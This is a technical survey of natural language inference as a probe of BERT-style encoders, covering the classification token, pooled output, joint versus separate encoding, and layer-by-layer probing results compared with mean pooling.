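# Natural language inference as a sentence-level probe of BERT-style encoders through the classification token

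## Entailment, the classification token and how a probe reads it

Natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, is the task of judging whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers have long used the task to test language understanding, and they also use it to examine the internals of language models.

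An encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads text in both directions and produces a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from these vectors alone, while the encoder stays frozen. If a probe can tell entailment from contradiction on sentences it wasn't trained on, something in the vectors must differ between the two cases. How much that proves depends on details often missing from published scores, such as which vector the probe used and whether the encoder processed the two sentences together.

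### The task and its datasets

The standard example comes from the crowd-worker instructions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true of the same photo. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so it is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false. No single word in these sentences determines the label, since even "animals" suggests entailment only because the premise mentions dogs.

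The judgement is looser than logical proof, since workers were told to rely on what they knew about the world. It also needs a convention for whether the two sentences refer to the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe one event and are neutral if they describe two. Most such cases are treated as a single event because both sentences are tied to one photographed scene.

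Their dataset, SNLI, contains 570,152 pairs, nearly evenly split among the three labels. About 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses, one per label for each caption, without seeing the photos. Four more people then labelled each of some 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases and all five in 58%, and agreement was weakest on neutral. An individual annotator matched the consensus label 89% of the time, so part of a probe's shortfall from 100% comes from noise in the labels.

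MultiNLI, from 2018, follows the same method with more varied premises, drawn from nine sources of written and spoken American English, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024). *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022) reports that it has 433,000 pairs, about 392,000 of them for training. SICK-E is much smaller, with about 10,000 pairs and the same three labels. Its makers generated part of it automatically, which left spurious patterns in the data. RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) grew out of a series of challenge tasks with small hand-labelled sets. The version in GLUE, a widely used collection of nine language-understanding datasets, has 2,500 training pairs and only two labels, entailment or not. Large datasets can also contain clues to the label. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018) notes that a simple classifier reaches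 high accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone.

### One pair through BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model in two sizes. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers, 110 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers. The model takes a sentence pair as one sequence, in the form [CLS] premise [SEP] hypothesis [SEP]. [CLS] is the classification token, which stands for no word, and each [SEP] is a separator. If each word and full stop counts as one token, the sequence with the sentence about dogs as premise and the one about animals as hypothesis is 16 tokens long. Each layer of BERT-base therefore outputs 16 vectors of 768 numbers.

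Before the first layer, each token's vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence. For the classification token, all three are the same for every input, so a probe that read its starting vector could do no better than guess. Any information the token later holds about the two sentences must come from other positions.

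Attention is the mechanism that brings it there. In each layer the model computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update the classification token, it takes the dot product of that token's query q with the key kⱼ of each token j, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that add up to one:

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √64) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √64)

The output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these weights. Each layer of BERT-base does this in 12 parallel "heads", each of which produces 64 numbers. The layer then joins the results and combines them with the token's previous vector. A head that gives a lot of weight to "dogs" and "animals" copies a learned summary of those two tokens into the classification token's vector.

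The other tokens go through the same process at the same time. After the first layer, the vector for "animals" may already contain information about "dogs", so from the second layer on, the classification token can collect the results of comparisons between words as well as the words themselves. Words in the premise and hypothesis can be compared this way because the two sentences share one sequence. Devlin and colleagues point out that self-attention over a concatenated pair includes attention between the two sentences in both directions.

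### What trains this position

Pretraining, the phase in which BERT learns from unlabelled text, encourages the model to put a summary in the first vector, though nothing in the architecture requires it. One of the two pretraining objectives is to predict hidden words. The other, next-sentence prediction, is to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first. Half the time it did; otherwise it is a random passage from the corpus. The model must make this prediction from the classification token, and the finished BERT is right 97% to 98% of the time.

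Next-sentence prediction resembles NLI in form, since both tasks join two pieces of text into one sequence and assign one label to the relation between them. It is much easier, because a change of topic often reveals the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a man goes to the store and the next sentence is about flightless penguins. The three hypotheses about the dogs, by contrast, all stay on topic and differ in whether they are true. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the final vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", because it was trained with next-sentence prediction.

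RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT with the same basic architecture, puts its own start-of-text marker first but drops next-sentence prediction. The evidence on whether this lowers accuracy is mixed. In Devlin and colleagues' comparison, BERT-base fell from 84.4% to 83.9% on MultiNLI without the objective. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, got 84.0% with it and 84.7% without. They suggest that the earlier experiment may have removed the objective but kept feeding the model paired segments, which would make the comparison unfair. Both teams, however, measured accuracy after further training on MultiNLI, which can improve a poor first-position vector. The difference could matter more for a frozen encoder, since no part of RoBERTa's pretraining trains the first position to classify the whole input.

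### The raw vector and the pooled output

Two different vectors go by the name of "the [CLS] representation". One is the raw vector h, the 768 numbers that the last layer outputs at the first position. The other is the pooled output,

tanh(Wh + b),

where W is a 768-by-768 matrix, b is a vector of 768 numbers, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The BERT paper describes a classifier that sits directly on the final vector and does not mention this extra layer. The code that Google AI Language (2018) released does contain it, inside the model, and the usage example there feeds the pooled output to the classifier.

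Whether W holds anything learned depends on the encoder, but in the original BERT it does. A comment in Google's code reads "We assume that this has been pre-trained", and *BERT*, the documentation page for Hugging Face's model library, states that next-sentence prediction trains the layer. A printout of the model's parts in the forum thread *How downstream tasks work* shows that the two-way next-sentence classifier takes the pooled output as its input, so every correction from that classifier during training passes through W before reaching h.

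RoBERTa's pretraining, by contrast, does not train this layer. The thread *I got this warning after loading Roberta model from the checkpoint* shows that loading the standard roberta-base model produced a warning that the layer's weights and bias were "newly initialized", meaning random. *Some weights of BertModel were not initialized from the model checkpoint* records the same for a BERT trained only to predict hidden words. A random square matrix seldom destroys information outright, so a probe on RoBERTa's pooled output may still score well, but the layer's values change each time the model loads unless the random seed is fixed.

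RoBERTa's usual classifier avoids the problem by ignoring the pooled output. In MindNLP, an open-source language-processing library, the classifier passes the raw first vector through its own dense layer and a tanh before the output layer. This is sensible for fine-tuning, but a researcher who freezes the encoder and trains the classifier unchanged has a nonlinear probe with two layers and 592,899 parameters for three labels.

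Hugging Face's documentation used to say that the pooled output is usually not a good summary of a text's meaning and that averaging all the token vectors often works better. The developers removed this remark in version 3.1.0, a change noted in the thread *BertModel.forward() output caveat removed?*. Only a direct comparison of readouts can settle whether the advice was wrong, and its removal is not evidence that it was.

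### The linear probe

The simplest probe of the classification token computes

p = softmax(Vh + c).

V is a matrix with one row of 768 numbers per label, and c has one number per label. Each label's score is the dot product of its row with h, plus its number from c. Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction give probabilities of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

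Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss over the training pairs, where the loss for one pair is −log p(correct label). In the example the loss is 0.24 if the correct label is entailment and 3.24 if it is contradiction, so confident errors add the most to the average. A probe that has learned nothing and gives each label a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. Training adjusts only V and c, which for three labels contain 3 × 768 + 3 = 2,307 numbers. The boundaries between labels are flat surfaces in the 768-dimensional space, so the probe can succeed only if the encoder already produces vectors that flat surfaces can roughly separate into the three relations.

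Freezing the encoder also lets a researcher calculate the vectors once, store them, and train many probes on them with little computation.

Fine-tuning starts from nearly the same formula, but training also updates all 110 million of the encoder's parameters. Dive into Deep Learning's *Natural Language Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through the procedure on SNLI. Only the final three-way layer starts from scratch, while the encoder and the pooling layer start from their pretrained values and keep learning. The chapter's small demonstration model reaches about 79% on the test set after training on 549,367 pairs. BERT-base, fine-tuned the same way, reached 84.6% on MultiNLI in 2018. These scores measure what an encoder can learn from labelled examples, so a probe is needed to measure how much of the distinction between entailment and contradiction its vectors already held.

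### Encoding two sentences together or apart

So far the encoder has processed both sentences as one sequence, which is called joint encoding. In separate encoding, it processes the premise alone to produce a vector u, then the hypothesis alone to produce a vector v. **A separately encoded classification token holds no information about the other sentence**, because there was no attention between the two sentences. The probe therefore has to do any comparison.

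Conneau and Kiela (2018), in *SentEval*, a toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors, give the probe this input:

[u, v, |u − v|, u * v]

The last two parts are the element-wise absolute difference and product of the two vectors. With BERT-base, the input has 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers, and a linear probe for three labels has 3 × 3,072 + 3 = 9,219 parameters, about four times as many as in the joint case.

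If the probe received only u and v, its score for a label would be r · u + s · v plus a constant, where r and s are rows of learned weights. Replacing the premise would then shift the score by the same amount whatever the hypothesis says. The probe could learn that some premises and some hypotheses tend to go with a certain label, but nothing about how the two fit together. The difference and the product supply that information, though crudely, because they compare each number in u only with the number at the same position in v.

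Swapping the two sentences also leaves |u − v| and u * v unchanged, even though entailment depends on their order. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the reverse is not true. The probe can therefore get information about which sentence is the premise only from the plain u and v terms. Swapping the sentences changes a label's score by exactly (r − s) · (v − u), where r and s are the label's weights on u and v. For each label, the linear probe can thus detect sentence order only along one fixed line in the vector space, such as one along which sentences become more specific.

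Scores from joint and separate encoding therefore measure different things, even on the same sentence pairs. A good joint score means that the relation is easy to read from the vector the encoder produces when given both sentences, while a good separate score means that each vector preserves enough of its own sentence for a simple comparison to identify the relation. An encoder that detects entailment by matching words across the pair could get a good joint score and a bad separate one.

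### The two halves of SentEval

SentEval, a common source of tasks for such probes, has two parts. The first consists of transfer tasks, which resemble practical applications: classifying the sentiment of film and product reviews, identifying question types, detecting paraphrases, rating sentence similarity, and NLI on SNLI and SICK-E. The sentence vectors stay fixed while the toolkit trains either logistic regression (the linear probe above) or a network with one hidden layer. It uses a separate vector for each sentence, so its NLI tasks encode the premise and hypothesis separately.

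Scores on these tasks need to be compared with a baseline. In Conneau and Kiela's 2018 results, an average of pretrained word vectors, which ignores word order, already reached 78.5% on SICK-E with logistic regression. SkipThought, a sentence encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences, reached 79.5%.

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks because transfer tasks are hard to interpret. For example, a system may detect entailment in SICK largely by looking for negation words. Each probing task isolates one simple property of a single sentence and has 100,000 training sentences, drawn from books and balanced across the possible answers.

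| Task | Type | What the probe predicts | Classes | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | surface | number of words, in bands | 6 | 100 |
| WC | surface | which of 1,000 chosen words occurs | 1,000 | 100 |
| BShift | syntactic | whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 2 | 98 |
| TreeDepth | syntactic | depth of the parse tree | 8 | 84 |
| TopConst | syntactic | sequence of top-level phrases | 20 | 84 |
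| Tense | semantic | tense of the main verb | 2 | 85 |
| SubjNum | semantic | singular or plural subject | 2 | 88 |
| ObjNum | semantic | singular or plural object | 2 | 86.5 |
| SOMO | semantic | whether a noun or verb is out of place | 2 | 81.2 |
| CoordInv | semantic | whether two clauses have changed order | 2 | 85 |

The upper bounds are estimates. For the tasks whose labels come from an automatic parser, such as TreeDepth and Tense, the bound is the share of labels that a linguist judged correct. For the three tasks with altered sentences, the bound is the accuracy of human judges.

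Even on these narrow tasks, a high score can be misleading. Averaged word vectors do well on Tense, but the probe doesn't need to find the main verb, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The same vectors perform at chance on BShift, SOMO and CoordInv, so a good score on those three is better evidence that an encoder represents more than a bag of words. None of the ten tasks involves a relation between two sentences.

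All of these are sentence-level tasks, with one label for the whole input. A token-level task has a label for every word or span, such as its part of speech or whether it names a person, and the probe's input is the vector at that word's position. Devlin and colleagues tested frozen BERT vectors only on a token-level task, named entity recognition. A small recurrent network on top of the frozen vectors scored 96.1 F1, against 96.4 for the fine-tuned model.

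That near tie does not carry over to entailment. The vector for "Paris" starts out as the learned vector for that word, which gives a token-level probe much of its answer. The classification token starts out as the same vector for every input, so a sentence-level probe can work only if the encoder has combined information from many words and moved the result to the one position the probe reads. When a token-level probe fails, this suggests that the word's vector lacks the property, at least in a form the probe can use. A failure on the classification token is more ambiguous, because the relevant information may still be spread over the word vectors.

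## Layer-by-layer probes of frozen encoders

BERT-base outputs a vector for the classification token at each of its 12 layers, and a researcher can train a separate linear probe on each one. The encoder needs only one pass per input to produce all 12 vectors. Plotting the probes' accuracy on unseen examples against layer number shows how easy the label is to read at each depth, with accuracy at the level of guessing before layer 1.

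The encoder has to stay frozen for the layer-by-layer curve to show what pretraining produced. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that if the encoder kept learning, it could reorganise its vectors to suit the probe's task.

### What a peak means

Even if a new linear classifier predicts entailment most accurately from the layer-9 vector, the encoder may not work out the relation between the sentences at that layer. An earlier layer may have done so at the position of some word, and layer 9 may only have copied the result to the classification token.

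*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) probed a BERT model trained on NLI at three positions in every layer: a word in the premise, the corresponding word in the hypothesis, and the classification token. At the two word positions, probes could predict the entailment label from layer 1 onwards. At the classification token, they could predict the relation between the two words from layer 3, but the label reliably only from layer 5. Probing only the classification token would therefore have placed the label's first appearance four layers too late.

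A drop in accuracy after the peak is also ambiguous. Later layers may move the information to other positions, or keep it in a form that a linear probe can't separate. Small differences between layers may be noise. At 60% accuracy on MultiNLI's 9,815 development pairs, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the exact peak of a nearly flat curve means little.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of analogies in language models, cites a 2022 finding by Niu and colleagues that some reported layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. It also cites Belinkov's warning from the same year that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe finds in it.

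### Ten sentence properties in BERT-base

The best-known layer-by-layer results for the classification token come from Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* They ran SentEval's ten probing tasks on every layer of BERT-base and let the toolkit search for the best classifier, so the probes weren't necessarily linear. They also ran the same tasks on an untrained BERT with random weights. The last two columns below give the trained model's lead over the untrained one at the same layer, in percentage points.

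| Task | Layer 1 (%) | Peak (%) | Peak layer | Layer 12 (%) | Lead at peak | Lead at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen (sentence length) | 93.9 | 96.2 | 3 | 69.5 | +3.9 | −21.4 |
| WC (which word occurs) | 24.9 | 69.8 | 4 | 49.1 | +69.6 | +49.0 |
| TreeDepth | 35.9 | 41.3 | 6 | 34.7 | +13.0 | +6.9 |
| SubjNum | 77.6 | 88.1 | 6 | 84.0 | +21.9 | +20.2 |
| TopConst (top-level phrases) | 63.6 | 84.1 | 7 | 76.5 | +39.5 | +37.2 |
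| ObjNum | 76.7 | 82.2 | 7 | 78.7 | +21.1 | +18.4 |
| BShift (swapped words) | 50.3 | 87.0 | 9 | 86.4 | +37.1 | +36.4 |
| Tense | 82.2 | 90.0 | 9 | 89.5 | +28.0 | +27.7 |
| CoordInv (swapped clauses) | 53.9 | 78.7 | 9 | 74.9 | +28.9 | +25.4 |
| SOMO (word out of place) | 49.9 | 65.2 | 12 | 65.2 | +15.3 | +15.3 |

The probes' accuracy at predicting sentence length falls from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12, while their accuracy at detecting swapped clauses rises from 53.9%, close to chance, to 78.7% at layer 9.

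The untrained model predicts sentence length with about 91% accuracy even at layer 12, probably because attention with random weights is close to a plain average, and the average of the position vectors changes with the number of words. Pretraining therefore contributes almost nothing to a high score on length, and from layer 6 on the trained model scores lower than the untrained one. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the vectors store more complex information at the expense of such simple features. On swapped clauses, the untrained model stays at about 50% at every layer, so any accuracy the trained model has above that comes from pretraining.

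Jawahar and colleagues summarise the table as a hierarchy, with surface features in the lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. The results fit this only loosely. Subject number, which SentEval classes as semantic, peaks at layer 6, earlier than the syntactic task of identifying the sequence of top-level phrases. Accuracy on tense is already 82.2% at layer 1 and rises by less than eight points after that. A clearer division is between tasks that can largely be solved by knowing which words are present, which score well in early layers, and the three that require word order or fit between words (BShift, CoordInv and SOMO). Those three start at chance and peak at layer 9 or later.

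A few scores equal or exceed SentEval's estimated upper bounds. The Tense score is 90.0%, above the bound of 85%. This is possible because the labels come from an automatic parser, and a probe trained on them can also learn the parser's regular mistakes.

Jawahar and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement, this time with a probe on the position of the hidden verb. Accuracy depended far more on depth when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. With one such noun, accuracy rose from 40.4% at layer 1 to 75.7% at layer 8, whereas with none it was already 90.9% at layer 1 and never rose above 95.7%.

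Later work has extended these curves. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) applied the design to BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, before and after fine-tuning, with 390 probes in total. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) reports a much steeper rise. Its probes had to identify which of four constructions, or patterns linking a verb to its subject and objects, a sentence used. At layer 1, accuracy was near the 25% expected from guessing, and from layer 2 on it was above 90%, at the classification token as well as at the words. Some sentence-level labels therefore need few layers. A construction may be recognisable from the verb and a few neighbouring words, while detecting that two clauses have been swapped requires the encoder to relate two longer stretches of text.

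Entailment should need at least as much, but the ten tasks can't confirm this because each gives the encoder only one sentence. The swapped-clause task comes closest, since its label depends on how two clauses fit together, but a probe could still rely on local clues. If the first clause begins with "he" and the second names John, that suggests a swap whatever the clauses mean. In another experiment, Jawahar and colleagues used only the premises from SNLI to test whether a tree-shaped formula could approximate BERT's vectors.

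### Frozen features on entailment itself

Published MultiNLI results for frozen BERT-base differ by 30 points. *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) found almost no difference between frozen features and full fine-tuning. Both scored 84.6% on MultiNLI, and on SICK-E frozen features scored 84.8% and fine-tuning 85.8%. *AdapterFusion* (2020) includes a baseline that trains only a classification head on frozen BERT-base. It scored 54.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 84.1% for full fine-tuning.

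The difference comes from what the researchers put on top of the encoder. Peters and colleagues fed a learned mixture of all the layers, for every token, into ESIM. ESIM is an NLI model with its own recurrent layers and attention between premise and hypothesis, so it can compare the sentences itself, and its score is weak evidence of whether BERT has already compared them. Peters and colleagues advise adding many task parameters to frozen encoders. On named entity recognition, removing the recurrent network from the frozen set-up cut the score from 95.5 to 91.9 F1. They did find one sign that BERT contributes to the comparison. With ESIM on top in both cases, encoding the premise and hypothesis jointly reached 85.5% on SICK-E's development set, compared with 81.2% for encoding them separately.

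The simple head in *AdapterFusion* is much closer to a probe. On SICK it reached 76.3%, against 87.3% for fine-tuning. The head's score is slightly below the 78.5% that Conneau and Kiela got from averaged word vectors, although their probe also received the difference and product of the two sentence vectors. On RTE the head scored 61.4% and fine-tuning 65.4%. This gap is small mainly because fine-tuning also does badly on such a small training set.

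Newer encoders show the same pattern. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) lists MultiNLI accuracy for six of them, both after fine-tuning and with a linear probe on the frozen model.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Fine-tuned (%) | Linear probe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 304 | 91.9 | 76.6 | 15.3 |
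| Electra | 258 | 88.7 | 69.2 | 19.5 |
| ModernBERT | 352 | 90.8 | 63.7 | 27.1 |
| CrossBERT | 279 | 86.4 | 61.6 | 24.8 |
| BERT, modern version | 239 | 86.5 | 58.6 | 27.9 |
| NeoBERT | 198 | 88.9 | 47.9 | 41.0 |

These probes use the average of all token vectors in the last layer, so the figures are only a rough guide to the classification token. The researchers fitted each probe on at most 10,000 examples, a small part of MultiNLI's training set, and more data might raise the scores.

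NeoBERT beats the modern BERT by 2.4 points after fine-tuning but trails it by 10.7 under the probe, so a fine-tuned score is a poor guide to how easily a probe can read information from a frozen encoder. The two best encoders under the probe, DeBERTaV3 and Electra, were both trained to judge whether the word at each position is original or a plausible alternative inserted by a small helper model. ModernBERT, NeoBERT and the modern BERT were trained to predict hidden words instead. Dervishi and colleagues trained Electra and their own BERT on the same text with the same architecture, so the training task is the likely cause of the 10.6-point difference between those two. But they caution that Electra does badly when its vectors are used as general sentence embeddings, for example in search.

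In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained two small encoders from scratch on Wikipedia for three epochs. When the premise and hypothesis were encoded separately, using averaged token vectors and SentEval's four-part input, both encoders reached about 51% on MultiNLI, where guessing gives 33%. Despite very little training, they scored only a few points below the frozen BERT-base head in *AdapterFusion*, though the two set-ups differ in several ways.

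### Where accuracy peaks in 25 models

All these NLI scores come from a fixed readout, so they don't show how performance varies across layers. Peters and colleagues plotted scores by layer for two other sentence-pair tasks, paraphrase and similarity, and found that the curves were mostly flat after the fourth layer of BERT-base.

*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence so far, with probes of every layer of 25 models that have 66 million to 581 million parameters. Twelve are encoders trained mainly on predicting hidden words or on related tasks, including RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3, ModernBERT and three versions of BERT. The others are sentence encoders, encoder-decoders such as T5, decoders such as GPT-2, and one state-space model, which uses no attention. The 13 datasets cover single-sentence classification, sentence pairs, graded similarity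 and multiple-choice questions. The four sentence-pair datasets are SNLI and MultiNLI for inference, MRPC for paraphrases, and QQP for duplicate questions.

The researchers trained a linear probe and a two-layer network at every layer, with three random seeds, for each compatible combination of model, dataset and readout. Averaging over the seeds gave 617 curves, which they call runs. They recorded whether each curve peaked in the first, middle or final third of the model. In a 12-layer encoder, the final third is roughly layers 9 to 12.

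With the classification token as readout, 163 of 244 runs (66.8%) peaked late and 27 (11.1%) peaked early. With the mean of all tokens, 88 of 144 runs (61.1%) peaked early. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because every mean-readout run used single-sentence classification, while the classification-token runs covered all four task types. But the contrast holds on the single-sentence datasets alone, where the published counts imply that at most 11 of 107 classification-token runs peaked early.

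For entailment, the sentence-pair runs matter most. Of these 158 runs, 96 use SNLI or MultiNLI. Overall, 13.3% peaked early, 30.4% in the middle and 56.3% late, but half of the runs used a special readout that merges averaged vectors from the two sentences. Subtracting those leaves 79 runs on the classification token:

| Readout on sentence-pair tasks | Runs | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
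| Classification token | 79 | 3 (3.8%) | 18 (22.8%) | 58 (73.4%) |
| Merged sentence-pair vector | 79 | 18 (22.8%) | 30 (38.0%) | 31 (39.2%) |

Late peaks are thus even more common on sentence pairs than in the classification-token runs as a whole. They do not come only from tiny differences on flat curves, since a layer in the first third came within one percentage point of the best layer in just 15.2% of the 79 runs. Batra and colleagues attribute the late peaks to this readout's dependence on later aggregation, which one would expect of a token that starts with no information about the input.

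The study reports no separate scores for SNLI or MultiNLI, by model or overall, so a late peak could be at 50% or 75% accuracy. It also doesn't specify how sentence pairs were fed to the encoder for the classification-token readout. The researchers write of "merging two representations", which suggests that they encoded each sentence separately. If they did, a late peak would mean that single-sentence meaning is easiest to compare in late layers. If they encoded each pair jointly, it would mean that the result of the comparison itself becomes readable there.

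Some independent evidence supports this. *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University (Ramos Fernandez, 2026), cites a 2023 study by Pirozelli and colleagues in which probes of encoders could distinguish valid from invalid logical arguments mostly in the higher layers.

### The cost of using the last layer

A late peak may come before the last layer. Across 383 runs on the 12 encoders, Batra and colleagues found that the last layer was the best in 23.5% of runs and among the best three in 38.9%. Using the best layer for each run instead of the last would have raised the average score by 3.0 points. The gain was 2.4 points for the classification token and about 2.2 for sentence-pair tasks across all models and readouts. These gains are somewhat too high, because the best of a dozen noisy scores beats any one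 fixed choice even when all the layers are equally good.

Finding the best layer normally takes labelled data and a probe at every depth, so Batra and colleagues built a selector that needs no labels. It scores each layer by how widely and stably its vectors spread, mildly favouring layers about four fifths of the way up. On the classification token, it beat the last layer by 0.6 points out of a possible 2.4. A learned mixture of all the layers, similar to the one Peters and colleagues used, did 0.8 points worse than the last layer alone. On sentence pairs, the selector and the mixture were practically tied, averaging 65.5% and 65.6% accuracy. Those averages combine three-way NLI with two-way paraphrase tasks, so they can't be used as NLI scores.

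The last layers probably score lower because they specialise in the pretraining task. In their modern BERT with 239 million parameters, Dervishi and colleagues found an average linear-probe score on GLUE of 67.4 at the last layer and 70.2 three layers earlier. A version with 1.21 billion parameters scored 64.6 at the last layer and 66.6 at the 20th. They conjecture that predicting hidden words ties the final vectors to individual words. The problem seems to worsen with size, since in a series of BERT models trained at increasing scale, the two largest scored lower when frozen than the smallest. MultiNLI scores dropped only at the largest model, while scores on the other tasks dropped sooner.

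No fixed rule such as "use a layer 60% of the way up" solves the problem. When *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) moved its probes from the last layer to that depth, average accuracy rose by 6.1 points on Bulgarian shop reviews and fell by 5.4 on an Italian legal dataset. An NLI probe that reads only the last layer can therefore underestimate an encoder by a few points, and the amount varies between encoders. That is enough to reverse a close ranking, but far too little to explain the gaps of 15 to 41 points between linear probes and fine-tuning.

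### Entailment in decoder models

Decoder models, the type behind most chatbots, process text only from left to right. The first token can't attend to anything after it, so a probe has to read a later position, and words in the premise can't attend to the hypothesis that follows. Ramos Fernandez trained linear probes at every layer of two such models, Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tiny Aya Global, on SICK and its Spanish, Dutch and Japanese translations. In both models and all four languages, the probes clearly beat a control task in the middle and later layers, even for Olmo in Japanese, where the model did very badly when asked for the answer directly. Decoders allow this comparison between a probe's predictions and the model's own answers, whereas an encoder such as BERT gives no NLI answer until someone trains a classifier on top. The thesis lists as a limitation that SICK may have been in the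 models' training data, which may partly explain the result.

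## The classification token compared with averaged and single tokens

A low probe score on the classification token may mean that the encoder lacks the information, or only that the information is in the other tokens' vectors. To find out which, researchers keep the encoder, layer, task and type of probe the same and change only the vector the probe reads. The usual alternative is the mean of all the token vectors. In BERT-base, both vectors have 768 dimensions, so a linear probe has the same number of parameters with either one, and a difference in accuracy can't be due to a more powerful probe.

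A linear probe on the mean works in a simple way. If r is the probe's row of weights for a label and the input has n tokens with vectors hⱼ, then

r · (1/n Σⱼ hⱼ) = 1/n Σⱼ (r · hⱼ)

When applied to the average of the token vectors, the probe in effect scores each token separately and averages the scores. It can't compare one token with another, so anything it detects about how the words fit together must already be present in individual token vectors. If the probe performs well on the average but poorly on the classification token, this suggests that the encoder has the information but hasn't gathered it in that token.

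### Four readouts of BERT

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, used logistic regression to test four readouts of pretrained BERT on SentEval's tasks: the classification token, the separator token, the mean, and the maximum, which takes the largest value across all tokens for each of the 768 numbers. They averaged each readout's results over the layers.

| Task category | Mean | Maximum | Classification token | Separator |
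|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.3 | 87.1 | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Semantic similarity | 84.5 | 80.7 | 34.1 | 13.0 |
| Surface information | 78.9 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Syntactic information | 86.0 | 75.7 | 78.2 | 72.2 |
| Text classification | 95.4 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 88.9 |
| Semantic information | 93.7 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 86.7 |

These figures are relative scores, not accuracies. Ma and colleagues divided each result by the best result any of their models achieved on the same task, then averaged within each category. If the best model had 85% accuracy on an entailment task, a score of 72.4 would mean about 62% accuracy, 89.3 would mean about 76%, and guessing with three balanced classes would score 39.

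The mean scores higher in every category, but two features of the design put the classification token at a disadvantage. The average over layers includes the early ones, where the token holds little information about the sentence, and Batra and colleagues found that probes on this token mostly peak in late layers while probes on the mean mostly peak in early ones. SentEval also encodes the premise and hypothesis separately. The 17-point gap on entailment therefore shows that the token is a poorer summary of one sentence, but it doesn't measure how well the token would represent a relation between two sentences encoded together.

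On entailment, the mean of BERT's top layer scored 88.8, only 0.6 points more than the 88.2 of averaged GloVe vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. Most of the mean's advantage over the token may therefore come from preserving which words each sentence contains. The large gap between the mean and the token on surface information, a category that includes identifying a word in the sentence, fits this explanation.

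On semantic similarity, the gap is 50 points. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) cites Reimers and Gurevych's finding that averaging consistently beats the classification token on this kind of task. It adds that BERT's sentence vectors did worse than averaged GloVe vectors on the standard similarity dataset STS-B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Behrendt and colleagues and describes the classification token as a bottleneck that discards useful information from other tokens and layers. Any readout that includes the other tokens can still use that information.

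### What fine-tuning changes

If the encoder often has information that the classification token lacks, fine-tuning could raise a probe's score just by moving that information into the token. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues tested this in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They trained linear probes on pretrained BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and ALBERT-base (a BERT variant that reuses one set of weights in every layer), and on versions fine-tuned on four datasets. They probed each layer using both the classification token and the mean of the token vectors.

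The probing tasks were the three from SentEval that can't be solved from word content alone: detecting two swapped words, a word out of place, and two swapped clauses. The fine-tuning datasets included CoLA, for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, SST-2, for judging whether a film review is positive, and RTE, the small entailment dataset. The table gives the average change in probing accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in percentage points.

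| Fine-tuned on | Probing task | Encoder | Classification token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | swapped words | BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 |
| CoLA | swapped words | RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| CoLA | swapped words | ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 |
| RTE | swapped clauses | BERT | −0.36 | +0.13 |
| RTE | swapped clauses | RoBERTa | +3.27 | −0.48 |
| RTE | swapped clauses | ALBERT | −0.44 | −0.38 |
| SST-2 | swapped words | BERT | −4.63 | −3.24 |
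| SST-2 | swapped words | RoBERTa | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| SST-2 | swapped words | ALBERT | −5.15 | −2.73 |

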